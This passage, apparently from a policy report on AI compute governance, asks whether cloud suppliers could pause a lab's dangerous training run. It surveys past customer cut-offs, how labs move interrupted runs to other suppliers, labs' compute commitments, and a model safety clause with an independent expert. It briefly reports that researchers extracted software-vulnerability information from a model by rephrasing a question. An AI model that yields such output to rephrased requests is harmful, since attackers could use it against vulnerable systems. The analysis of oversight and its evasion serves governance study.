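That ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, including those supplied by contractors. It does not revive the ban on all commercial activity, so it gives Amazon or Google no reason to stop renting machines to Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably do so.

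The majority's reasoning could also be used against a supplier that wanted to stop a lab. If AWS suspended a lab and that interrupted the military's use of the lab's models, the Pentagon might argue that AWS, too, could deny it the use of a system it relied on. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

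Anthropic's main suppliers kept supplying it after Hegseth's announcement, but this was a weak test of government power. The ban he announced had no legal basis, the formal orders gave the companies a lawful way to continue, and Amazon and Google had billions of dollars invested in the lab. A valid order banning the sale of compute to Anthropic would be much harder to resist.

### How suppliers responded to AI incidents in 2026

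In June 2026, a supplier acted on a safety concern about a lab's model by alerting the government rather than withdrawing machines. Amazon's researchers reportedly tested Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 and found they could get information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. Amazon took the finding to the White House, and the Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. According to *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), Anthropic took both models offline.

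Some reports suggested that Amazon had told Anthropic first. Anthropic called the flaws minor and said competitors' models could find the same information. Dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the ability as normal for any model that can write secure code.

Amazon's motives were also open to question, because it owned part of Anthropic but had competing models. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Roytburg that Amazon would often see Anthropic as "the enemy". Because Amazon went to the government, it did not have to prove that Anthropic had broken a contract, and it did not give up any rental income. Roytburg does not describe any interruption to the machines Amazon rented to Anthropic.

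Cloud companies had much less opportunity to act in the scandal over Grok, Musk's chatbot. In January 2026, regulators in several countries investigated after users had Grok create sexualised images of real women and children. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the Grok and X apps from their app stores. Because Grok ran mainly on xAI's own machines, the companies that distributed it were a better target for the senators than a cloud provider.

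### What the cases have in common

| Customer | Importance to the provider | Public pressure | Provider's legal exposure | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks | Very small | Intense, from politicians | Possible, because the cables were classified or confidential | Published cables | Removed within days |
| Parler | Small | Intense, after the Capitol riot | Limited, because US law largely protects hosts from liability for users' posts | Public posts | Suspended after about a day's notice |
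| Israeli military unit | Part of a large government customer | High, from the press and staff | Unclear | Press sources and Microsoft's records | Lost some services after seven weeks |
| Nayara Energy | Small | Low | High, because of EU sanctions | Official sanctions list | Suspended within days, then restored |
| Anthropic | Very large | High, from the Pentagon | Possible loss of military contracts | An order of doubtful legality | Not cut off by the three main cloud companies |

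The most consistent factor in these cutoffs is that the provider could easily prove its case. Each provider could point to published material, an official list or its own records, but a dangerous training run may leave no such evidence.

Public pressure helps explain the first three cut-offs, but Nayara shows that a provider may cut off a customer without it if the legal risk is high enough. Pressure also failed to make Amazon, Google or Microsoft abandon Anthropic, whose business was worth far more to them than Parler's was to AWS.

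These four cut-offs are weak evidence of what would happen to an AI lab. They involve only two providers, and several explanations fit them equally well. Parler, for example, was small and unpopular, and its breach was easy to prove, so we can't tell which of these mattered most. The list is also biased towards disputes that became news. Providers routinely suspend customers for fraud, spam or unpaid bills without much publicity, and a start-up that was cut off over a safety concern might prefer to keep quiet about it.

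Another difference is that WikiLeaks and Parler used AWS to host material that was already public, while a lab in the middle of a training run has usually not released anything. The two Amazon and two Microsoft cases concerned what the customer was already doing or who owned the customer. None required the provider to judge what an unfinished product might do later.

#### A small lab

A start-up on standard terms probably most resembles Parler. If its half-trained agent attacked a hospital's computers and the attack made the news, its cloud provider might suspend it within a day or two. A judge would probably not restore the service quickly, especially if the start-up could not deny the attack. Government pressure would also be more dangerous for a start-up than it was for Anthropic, because AWS's standard terms let AWS terminate a customer's agreement at a government's request.

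A private warning might achieve much less. If an engineer sent the provider a memo about a failed safety test, the provider would face no public outcry and have little evidence of its own, so it could easily decide to wait.

#### A large lab

A large lab could probably expect a slower and more limited response, like the one the Israeli ministry received. Microsoft cut off the unit 50 days after The Guardian's report. Suppose a newspaper revealed a dangerous test result on day 30 of a 90-day training run. A 50-day review would end on day 80, with ten days of training left. During the review, the lab could copy its checkpoint to another supplier, as the Israeli unit reportedly did with its recordings.

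Microsoft also disabled only the subscriptions it linked to surveillance. A provider that did the same to a large lab would switch off the training cluster but not the machines that serve the lab's customers. This would protect most of the provider's income and avoid disrupting hospitals or businesses that use the lab's models. But the lab could continue the run, more slowly, on some of the remaining machines.

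## Can labs escape the leverage with several suppliers or their own data centres?

The largest labs can escape most of a single supplier's leverage by renting from several, because they can continue an interrupted training run on machines they already have elsewhere. Dedicated data centres help less, since labs usually rent those too. Landlords, lenders, chip owners and power companies can then object in place of cloud companies, though few of them have a reason to. A sudden cut-off could still delay a newer lab's training run by several months if the lab has only one main cluster.

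### Moving an interrupted run

To continue a run elsewhere, a lab needs its latest checkpoint, its training data and a free cluster. The checkpoint takes minutes to copy over a fast link, but the data can take longer. Fifty trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) fill roughly 200 terabytes, which a link of 100 gigabits per second can carry in about four and a half hours. A 10-petabyte collection of images and video would take more than nine days over the same link.

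Engineers then have to fit the model to the new machines. Each chip in a large cluster holds only part of the model, so they have to divide it differently if the new cluster has fewer chips or less memory per chip. They also have to check that the model's error keeps falling as before, because small differences in how chips do arithmetic can make training unstable.

The AI company MosaicML moved a run this way in 2023. It began training MPT-30B, a mid-sized open model, on 440 Nvidia A100 chips, continued on 216 of them and finished on 256 of the newer H100s. Most of the software still worked because all the chips were Nvidia's, and MosaicML could plan each move in advance.

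Switching to another company's chips is harder. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, with Huawei engineers on site to help. The lab ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia's chips for training.

No frontier lab seems to have described moving a half-finished run to a new supplier. The known migrations happened between models or involved a lab's services, such as OpenAI's move to Microsoft's cloud, which was still going on after 17 months. Musk's xAI trained Grok 2 on about 24,000 chips rented from Oracle, then built Colossus 1 for its next model in 122 days, which was unusually fast. Anthropic typically arranges capacity 12 to 18 months before it is available, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026).

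A simple formula gives the delay to a run:

Delay = s + t(1/f − 1)

Here s is the number of days the run is stopped, t is the number of days the remaining training would have taken on the old cluster, and f is the new cluster's speed divided by the old one's. If a lab loses its machines without warning on day 30 of a 90-day run, t is 60.

| Situation | Days standing still | Speed of new cluster | Delay |
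|---|---|---|---|
| Lab moves the run to an equally fast cluster it already rents | 3 | 100% | 3 days |
| Lab moves it to a somewhat smaller cluster | 7 | 80% | 22 days |
| Start-up has to find a new cluster with the same type of chip | 45 | 50% | 105 days |
| Start-up also has to rewrite its software for another chip | 120 | 50% | 180 days |

The standstill times and speeds are assumptions, but they show how much a lab gains from having a second cluster already running. A large lab can also tolerate a short delay. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against model theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

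### How much compute has Anthropic committed to buy?

Anthropic has promised to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on compute, under purchase and lease agreements that run to 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) takes this total from the version of the prospectus filed on 10 November. Only $70.7 billion of this is due in the year to September 2027.

Several other reports give lower totals. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report, is based on a confidential draft of the prospectus. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Forlini and Kahn, 2026) is based on the first public version, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) is based on the amendment of 2 November.

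| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | KSL | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, SpaceX and AMD |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of signed deals, plus an estimate of $125–150 billion for capacity that starts in 2028–2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus chip leases |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September |
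| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | The same measure a week later |

The lowest total, $518.2 billion, is the sum of the six suppliers' figures. It includes $84.5 billion for SpaceX, most of which either side could cancel, and leaves out later deals and the leases on buildings. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that the early filings did not give a grand total and that their separate measures overlap. Adding them up would therefore count some deals twice.

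Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that the $895.4 billion total leaves out another $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price. But $213.8 billion of the total comes from deals that one side can still terminate, or that depend on the supplier obtaining money, buildings or permits.

### How Anthropic spreads its work

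Anthropic has added several smaller suppliers to its main ones. It agreed to pay the GPU cloud Nscale about $45 billion for capacity in West Virginia, at a site that Microsoft had decided not to take (Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO*). Augment's *Anthropic Signs $35B Cloud Deal With Lambda* describes a similar deal with Lambda, another GPU cloud, for capacity in Texas.

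| Supplier | Commitment | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Google's cloud | At least $121.3 billion | Mainly TPUs |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Mainly Trainium |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Nvidia |
| Leases arranged with Broadcom | $125.2 billion, excluding interest | TPUs |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Nvidia |
| Nscale | About $45 billion | Not stated |
| Lambda | About $35 billion | Nvidia |
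| AMD | More than $20 billion | AMD |

Anthropic has also committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a cloud company, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

Anthropic currently depends far more on one supplier than these sums suggest. No single supplier dominates the totals, but they cover many years. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, including $5.0 billion on short-term compute. Cape Fear Advisors points out that SpaceX's largest customer, reportedly Anthropic, paid SpaceX almost exactly $5.0 billion in the same quarter. If this is the same money, SpaceX received about half of Anthropic's spending on compute. Its share of the capacity would be smaller, because short-term compute costs significantly more.

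SpaceX's share will probably rise before it falls, because the rent it charges goes up in December and many of the sites that could replace it are unfinished. Nscale's, for example, should open at the end of 2027, months after SpaceX could first take its machines back.

Anthropic has little spare capacity in the meantime. It says in its prospectus that customers want more compute than it has, and Vaughan reports in *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* that the company is pressing its partners to build faster. To resume an interrupted run, Anthropic would probably have to take machines from its other work.

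A lab's ability to switch suppliers also depends on the type of chip. Anthropic's software sends each job to a suitable chip, but moving a half-finished run from Trainium to Nvidia chips is much harder. Anthropic could move a run on Nvidia chips from SpaceX to Microsoft, for example, or a run on TPUs from Google's cloud to the TPUs it leases. It has no comparable second source of Trainium, so Amazon could probably delay a Trainium run longer than any other supplier could delay a run on its machines.

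### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic Direct is the lab's plan to lease chips itself and install them in data centres that other companies build and run. Its partners find the land and power. Forlini reports that Anthropic will pay $125.2 billion over five-year leases, excluding interest. Anthropic commits to a building first and orders the chips later, once it knows better what it needs. The first of these data centres opened in 2026.

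Anthropic owns very little of this. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment. By the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, Global Data Center Hub reports.

Several kinds of landlord are involved. TeraWulf, the developer behind Lake Mariner, has signed a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic has partnered with the asset manager Macquarie and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, to create Theseus Infrastructure, which will build data centres and lease them to the lab. Macquarie-managed funds and GIC will own Theseus (Macquarie, 2026).

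Leasing chips protects Anthropic better than renting a cloud service on standard terms. KSL reports that neither side can cancel the Broadcom leases unless the other defaults, so if Anthropic keeps paying, the chips' owner would struggle to take them back over a safety concern. By contrast, AWS's standard terms would let AWS end the service on 30 days' notice.

But Anthropic Direct does not free the lab from Google. Google designed the leased TPUs and supports Fluidstack's rent at several sites. Forkast describes another project, a 1.6-gigawatt data centre with its own gas plant, for which Google is guaranteeing billions of dollars in lease and power payments. In return, Google is expected to receive 20% of the project, which would make it a part-owner of Anthropic's landlord. These guarantees oblige Google to pay if the tenant doesn't, so they give it no obvious right to stop a run, though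 it could refuse to guarantee the next site.

### Stargate and Colossus

Stargate is OpenAI's $500 billion plan for data centres. OpenAI expects to share the cost with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Ownership differs from site to site. Oracle rents the first site, in Abilene, Texas, and sublets it to OpenAI.

| | Anthropic's leased TPU sites | Stargate, Abilene | Colossus II |
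|---|---|---|---|
| Land and building | Developers such as TeraWulf | A venture of the developer Crusoe and the investor Blue Owl, on a campus developed by Lancium | SpaceX, through an xAI affiliate |
| Chips | A company that leases them to Anthropic | Oracle | SpaceX, plus a fund that leases some to it |
| Main debt | Loans to the developers and to the chips' owner | Loans to the building's owners, and Oracle's own debt | Loans to the fund, and the company's own debt |
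| Day-to-day operation | Fluidstack and other partners | Oracle | SpaceX |

In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would lease the Abilene site for 15 years and buy about $40 billion of Nvidia chips for it. Oracle could therefore switch off OpenAI's machines there much as a cloud company could, subject to a contract that is not public. To stop OpenAI's training, the landlords, Crusoe and Blue Owl, would have to act against Oracle, a tenant that owes them 15 years of rent.

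OpenAI leases some newer sites directly, without a cloud company in between. In January 2026 it agreed to lease a 1.2-gigawatt data centre in Milam County, Texas, from SB Energy, a developer in which both OpenAI and SoftBank had invested. It also has a lease, partly guaranteed by Nvidia, on a site in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI still needs someone to provide the chips for these sites.

SpaceX comes closest to owning everything. An xAI affiliate bought the Colossus II site in Memphis in 2025 for about $80 million. The older site, Colossus 1, is in a former Electrolux factory that belonged to a property company, Phoenix Investors, when xAI moved in. But even SpaceX leases some of its chips. In January 2026 Apollo announced that its funds had led a $3.5 billion financing for a company that would buy $5.4 billion of equipment, including Nvidia chips, and lease it to xAI. Under an ordinary equipment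 lease, that company could take back its machines if the rent wasn't paid, but not because of what SpaceX was training.

### Could the remaining suppliers object?

The operator is probably best placed to stop a run in a lab's dedicated data centre. Its staff work in the building and could turn off the power or the network within minutes. If Fluidstack did this without a contractual right to, Anthropic could sue it.

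Landlords know less than operators and have weaker rights. A commercial lease usually lets a landlord evict a tenant only for a default such as unpaid rent. Many of the newer suppliers also depend heavily on one lab. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Nscale holds a customer commitment worth 3,133 times its yearly revenue, so Nscale could hardly refuse that customer. The ratio is 2,057 for SB Energy and 9.9 for Oracle.

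Lenders have more power before construction than after it. According to the prospectus, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if a supplier's financing becomes unavailable. A bank with safety concerns could therefore refuse the loan for a cluster that a lab needs in two years. Another lender might make the loan instead, and a bank would normally worry more about whether the lab can pay than about safety.

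Nvidia may also be able to stop one site from opening, which would be a stronger power than it has over most customers. Lambda's deal with Anthropic includes $34.9 billion that depends on Lambda securing its data-centre lease. Augment reports that Nvidia holds the lease on that building, supplies the chips and has invested in Lambda. Nvidia might therefore block the site by refusing to let Lambda use the building, but it would lose a large sale of chips.

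A power company could stop every machine on a site at once, but it is unlikely to try. American utilities generally have to serve customers on equal terms and cannot refuse one because they dislike its business. More data centres are now planned with their own power stations, whose operators have no such duty. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of gas capacity planned for this purpose.

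The owner of a private gas plant depends on its tenant, though. Some of Anthropic's power and data-centre agreements last 20 years and require the company to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it, and to cover the full cost of fuel, according to Global Data Center Hub. An owner that switched off the power would risk that income and might have no other customer nearby.

### Newer labs

Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, founded by former OpenAI leaders, and Reflection AI, founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, have far fewer suppliers. Their founders may also be hard to overrule. The Information reported in 2025 that Thinking Machines founder Mira Murati's board vote outweighs all the other directors' votes combined.

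| Lab | Known supplier | Chips | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | Google Cloud | TPUs, as of April 2025 | Other clouds, after rewriting its software |
| Thinking Machines | Reportedly Google Cloud, with Nvidia systems planned | Nvidia | Any cloud with free Nvidia chips |
| Reflection AI | SpaceX | Nvidia | Any cloud with free Nvidia chips |

SSI looks the most dependent on one company. In April 2025 Google Cloud announced that it would sell TPUs to SSI, and Reuters reported that the lab had mainly used TPUs until then. Google's parent, Alphabet, had also invested in SSI. The lab has published little since, so it may have added other suppliers without announcing them. It set out to build a superintelligent model before selling any product, and a lab without customers can't switch machines from serving them to training.

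Thinking Machines plans to install a gigawatt of Nvidia systems, which would give it more choice. The lab might then depend less on cloud companies, depending on who owns and runs the site, but Nvidia would become more important to it either way.

Reflection rents common chips, but in an unusually large cluster. If SpaceX ended the lease, Reflection would have to find another supplier with that much spare capacity during a shortage.

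### Which labs could a single supplier delay?

No cloud company could interrupt a run that Google or SpaceX trains in its own data centres.

A single supplier could probably delay Anthropic or OpenAI by a few days to a few weeks, if the lab has another large cluster with the same type of chip and is willing to take it from other work. Switching clusters would be hardest if the run was using most of the lab's newest machines. A run that depended on Amazon's Trainium chips could lose several months, because Anthropic might have to adapt it to a different type of chip.

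Reflection and Thinking Machines could lose three or four months after a sudden cut-off, as in the third row of the table of delays. SSI could lose about six months if it still relies on TPUs and has to rewrite its software.

Notice shortens these delays considerably. If a start-up received 30 days' notice on day 30 of its 90-day run, it could keep training until day 60 while it looked for other machines. If the search took 45 days, the run would stop for 15 days, and the last 30 days of training would then take 60 days at half speed. The total delay would be 45 days, compared with 105 without notice. With the 90 days' notice in Reflection's contract, the run would finish on time.

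## Would a safety clause in compute contracts work?

A safety clause could work against a lab that trains on one supplier's machines, if the two companies agree in advance on what triggers a pause and who settles disputes about it. It would be much less effective against a lab with several suppliers, unless all its contracts contained the same clause. No public contract between a lab and a supplier includes a safety clause. Most proposals to give cloud providers a safety role would instead have them enforce government rules.

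### Proposals to give providers a role

Banks have to run know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is and what the service is for. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require similar checks on any cloud customer whose computing passes a threshold, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4. The provider would verify the company, its directors and its owners, and ask what the computing was for. It would also watch for use that didn't match the stated purpose and report high-risk customers to the government.

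Egan and Heim note that few banks complied with rules on reporting large cash transactions until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reporting. Some customers responded by splitting their transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold.

These checks mainly catch customers who hide who they are. A provider already knows who OpenAI and Anthropic are, and checking their identity would not show whether one of their runs was dangerous. The checks would help more if, before selling capacity to a lab, the provider also had to confirm that the lab followed safe-development practices. Egan and Heim suggest this for a future in which such practices are required.

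Heim, Egan and colleagues would give providers four roles: protecting models from theft, keeping records of large customers' computing, verifying what those customers tell regulators, and restricting service to those who break the rules. A provider could turn off a single job, slow it down or reduce the number of machines instead of cutting the customer off. They call for formal rules on when a lab may lose access and for a way to appeal. They also suggest that providers could add safety rules to their own terms of service and enforce them without a government, but they don't draft any.

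### US rules since 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to check their foreign customers and report any who trained very large models (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). The department could have restricted access for foreign customers involved in cyberattacks but, as Heim and colleagues pointed out, nobody would have had to stop a run because someone might misuse the model later. The proposal did not cover American labs.

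The proposal seems to have stalled. The government rescinded the executive order behind its AI provisions in January 2025, and in March the AGORA database of AI policies listed the proposal as not enacted (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*). *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports that critics also objected that such checks would conflict with privacy rules. Heim and colleagues answer that frontier training involves a few large companies, while privacy laws mainly protect individuals.

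Later proposals went further. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls for providers in every country to deny unverified users computing above a threshold, and for regulators to inspect the providers' records.

On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department began to restrict rented compute directly. Since 2009 it had held that renting out computing power was not an export (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The new rule requires a licence for anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre they know will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold for significant computing power equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already serve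 such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

The proposed Remote Access Security Act would confirm the department's authority over rented compute. The House has passed a broad version, but the Senate's version covers only customers who rent basic infrastructure. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, recommends adding managed services because the same customers could use them to train models. The bill was still moving through Congress in July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

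The new rule and the Senate bill depend mainly on a customer's nationality, not on what the customer is training. They would not affect a reckless lab in California, but a clause in the lab's compute contract could cover it.

### A model clause

The following clause is an illustration and does not come from a real contract. Most of its parts are comparable to terms in loan and insurance contracts.

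The lab and the provider must both be able to check whether the clause has been triggered, so "a dangerous run" is too vague a trigger. The clause would instead refer to the lab's published safety framework, in the version attached to the contract at signing, so that the lab could not escape the clause by weakening the framework later. The lab would test the model after every tenth of the run and send the provider a certificate, signed by the lab's head of safety, stating that the model had crossed no danger threshold or that the promised safeguards were in place. It would report any crossing within a day.

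A provider can usually see how far a training run has progressed but not how the model behaves, so a safety clause needs a trigger that the provider can detect without the lab's help. Loan agreements often require a borrower to certify regularly that its debts are below an agreed limit, and failing to send the certificate can itself be a default. Some catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to pass on the risk of disasters, pay out when an earthquake exceeds a set magnitude, so nobody has to argue about the damage. A compute contract could similarly let the provider act if the model crossed a threshold without the required safeguards, or if the lab failed to send a certificate.

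An independent expert named in the contract would settle any dispute within ten days of the pause. The expert would read the test results in confidence and decide whether the model crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are in place. Lenders to large construction projects use an independent engineer in a similar way, releasing each instalment only after the engineer has certified the work. The outside auditor that a lab hires under the White House accord could do this job, but the provider should have an equal say in choosing the auditor.

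**Notice.** The provider would give the lab's whole board 48 hours' written notice, so the directors could order a pause themselves. The provider could act immediately if the model was already attacking other computers. American boiler and machinery insurance commonly lets the insurer suspend cover immediately, by written notice, when it finds a machine in a dangerous condition. But the insurer can't switch off the machine, so a compute provider would have much more power.

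To begin a pause, the lab would save a checkpoint, and the provider would then shut down 95% of the machines used for that run and no others. The lab could use the remaining 5% to test the checkpoint and build the safeguards. It would keep access to its data but promise not to continue the run elsewhere until the expert lifted the pause. The closest loan term is the lender's right to withhold further instalments after a default without demanding immediate repayment.

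**Payment.** The lab would keep paying rent, but the provider would refund it for the days of the pause if the expert found no valid trigger. On a cluster that costs $200 million a month, ten days' rent is about $67 million. If q is the probability that the expert agrees with the provider, the provider's expected loss is:

(1 − q) × $67 million

The refund would discourage weak claims, because a provider that was 80% sure of its claim would expect to lose about $13 million, while one that was 20% sure would expect to lose about $53 million. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave also requires OpenAI to keep paying if an official suspension results solely from OpenAI's own breach. If a confirmed pause lasted more than 90 days, the provider could rent the machines to someone else and charge the lab only for any shortfall.

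The contract would protect the provider from damages by stating that a pause made in good faith under this procedure is not a breach, and that the refund is the lab's only remedy. It would also let the provider share evidence with the expert despite its duty of confidentiality. The provider would lose this protection if it misrepresented the evidence or used the idle machines for its own models. US law protects banks from lawsuits by customers whose suspicious transactions they report, but a contract clause can't protect a provider as broadly as a statute because it binds only the companies that sign it.

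### An example of the clause in use

Suppose a founder-controlled lab rents one cluster for $200 million a month and is on day 30 of a 90-day training run. In its published framework, the lab promised that if a model could break into well-defended company networks, it would pause training until certain safeguards were in place. A test that day shows that the model can do this. The safeguards aren't ready, but the founder orders training to continue.

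| | The lab reports the result | The founder hides the result |
|---|---|---|
| Provider has a trigger | Day 31 | Day 36, when a certificate is missing |
| Run pauses | Day 33 | Day 38 |
| Expert decides by | Day 43 | Day 48 |
| Training left at the pause | 57 days | 52 days |

The clause is much faster than an ordinary right to leave the contract, which usually requires 30 or 90 days' notice.

If the founder hides the result, the clause works only if the head of safety refuses to sign a false certificate. The founder could pressure that person or appoint someone more obedient. But lying to a supplier to keep the machines could be fraud, which gives the signer a personal reason to refuse. The contract could also let any employee send evidence directly to the expert and bar the lab from punishing them for it.

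The founder might sue to restart the machines. The lab would have a weak case, because it had agreed to the procedure and the judge would only have to decide whether the provider had followed it.

Loading the checkpoint onto another supplier's cluster would be more effective. That would break the lab's promise, and the provider could ask a court to stop the lab, but would first have to find out. This lab rents only one cluster, so the expert would probably decide before the lab found another.

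If the expert confirmed the pause, the lab would pay about $6.7 million a day for mostly idle machines. That would give the founder a strong reason to finish the safeguards, but also a reason to rush them, so the expert would have to check them before lifting the pause.

### Objections to private enforcement

Providers are poor judges of AI risk, so the clause requires them only to check whether they have received a valid certificate, and it leaves disputes about the tests to an expert. But its effectiveness then depends on the quality of the lab's own thresholds. Many published frameworks are weak, and a new start-up may not have one. The contract could include default thresholds for such a lab, although the provider would have to choose them or adopt someone else's. A model could also be dangerous in a way that nobody had thought to test for.

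A provider that competes with the lab might abuse the clause. Google or SpaceX might be willing to refund $67 million to delay a rival by ten days. The contract could discourage this by doubling the refund and barring the provider from ordering another pause for a year after a rejected one. SpaceX already has a broader power, because it can leave its agreements with Anthropic without a reason. A lab could offer to accept the safety clause if the supplier gave up that right, which would leave the supplier less room for abuse than it has now.

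Governments might also exploit the arrangement. Heim and colleagues warn that states would have strong incentives to misuse any access they gained through compute providers. In 2022, they note, the US government used a surveillance law to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. The model clause gives the provider no new access to a lab's data, and an official's request would not trigger it. An official could still pressure the expert privately, as the Pentagon publicly pressured Anthropic's suppliers. Choosing an expert with no government contracts would reduce that risk, and publishing a summary of each decision would make interference easier to spot.

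Customers could choose a supplier without the clause. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a similar problem with identity checks, where a customer refused by one provider can split its work among others or move it to another country. A chip shortage makes switching harder, but a lab with several offers would probably reject the one with a safety clause. This objection is hard to answer while only one provider has the clause.

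The clause also can't cover a lab that trains in its own data centres. A company has little reason to enforce rules against itself, so Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and whistleblower protection in such cases. Technical change could make the problem worse, because large runs on scattered hardware have become more feasible, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026).

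### Could one provider adopt the clause alone?

The direct cost to a lab would be small. If a lab renting the cluster for $200 million a month expected a 2% chance each year of a one-month pause, it would expect to pay an average of $4 million a year for idle machines, less than 0.2% of its annual rent. A provider could offset that with a discount. The lab would worry more about losing its lead during a pause and about giving a supplier any control over its research.

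The provider would have worries too. Its lenders might fear a dispute over the rent, even though the lab would have to keep paying. If the provider had a right to stop a dangerous run and didn't use it, victims might blame it for the harm. A provider competing for a contract worth billions of dollars has little reason to accept these problems when its competitors don't.

#### A common standard

If most providers used the clause, a lab could no longer avoid it by switching supplier. Trade associations already publish standard loan terms that banks can choose to use, and an association of cloud companies could publish a safety clause in the same way. The companies would need legal advice, because an agreement to refuse labs that rejected the clause could be an illegal boycott. Egan and Heim recommend that the US government publish guidance on what competing providers may tell each other.

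A standard could also address the problem of a lab moving its checkpoint. Many loan agreements contain a cross-default term, under which a default on one loan counts as a default on another. Compute contracts could likewise extend a pause that the expert confirms under one contract to the same run under all the others. Each supplier would agree to this separately with the lab. The lab could then resume the run only on its own machines or with a supplier that had not adopted the standard.

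#### A regulator's order

A binding order would largely remove the provider's fear of being sued, and a regulator could send the same order to every supplier at once. It would also fit existing contracts. CoreWeave, for example, may already suspend OpenAI's service if a regulator with authority over CoreWeave demands it. But Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that the US government would need new powers to make providers halt training runs for safety reasons, and the November 2026 rule grants that power only for certain foreign customers. A law could instead require a safety clause in large compute contracts and leave each decision to the independent expert, so that officials would have less chance to choose which labs to target.

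#### A request from the buyer

A provider would have little reason to refuse the clause if the lab itself asked for it. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave already lets OpenAI request a suspension, so a lab could start by giving its board's safety committee authority to make such a request. This would need no new law and no agreement among suppliers.

Founders who want to keep full control are the least likely to ask for a safety clause. Their investors could make the clause a condition of new funding, and a bank or government department could require it before buying the lab's models. A lab that needs new funding to pay its rent, as Reflection probably does, might find it hard to refuse an investor's condition.
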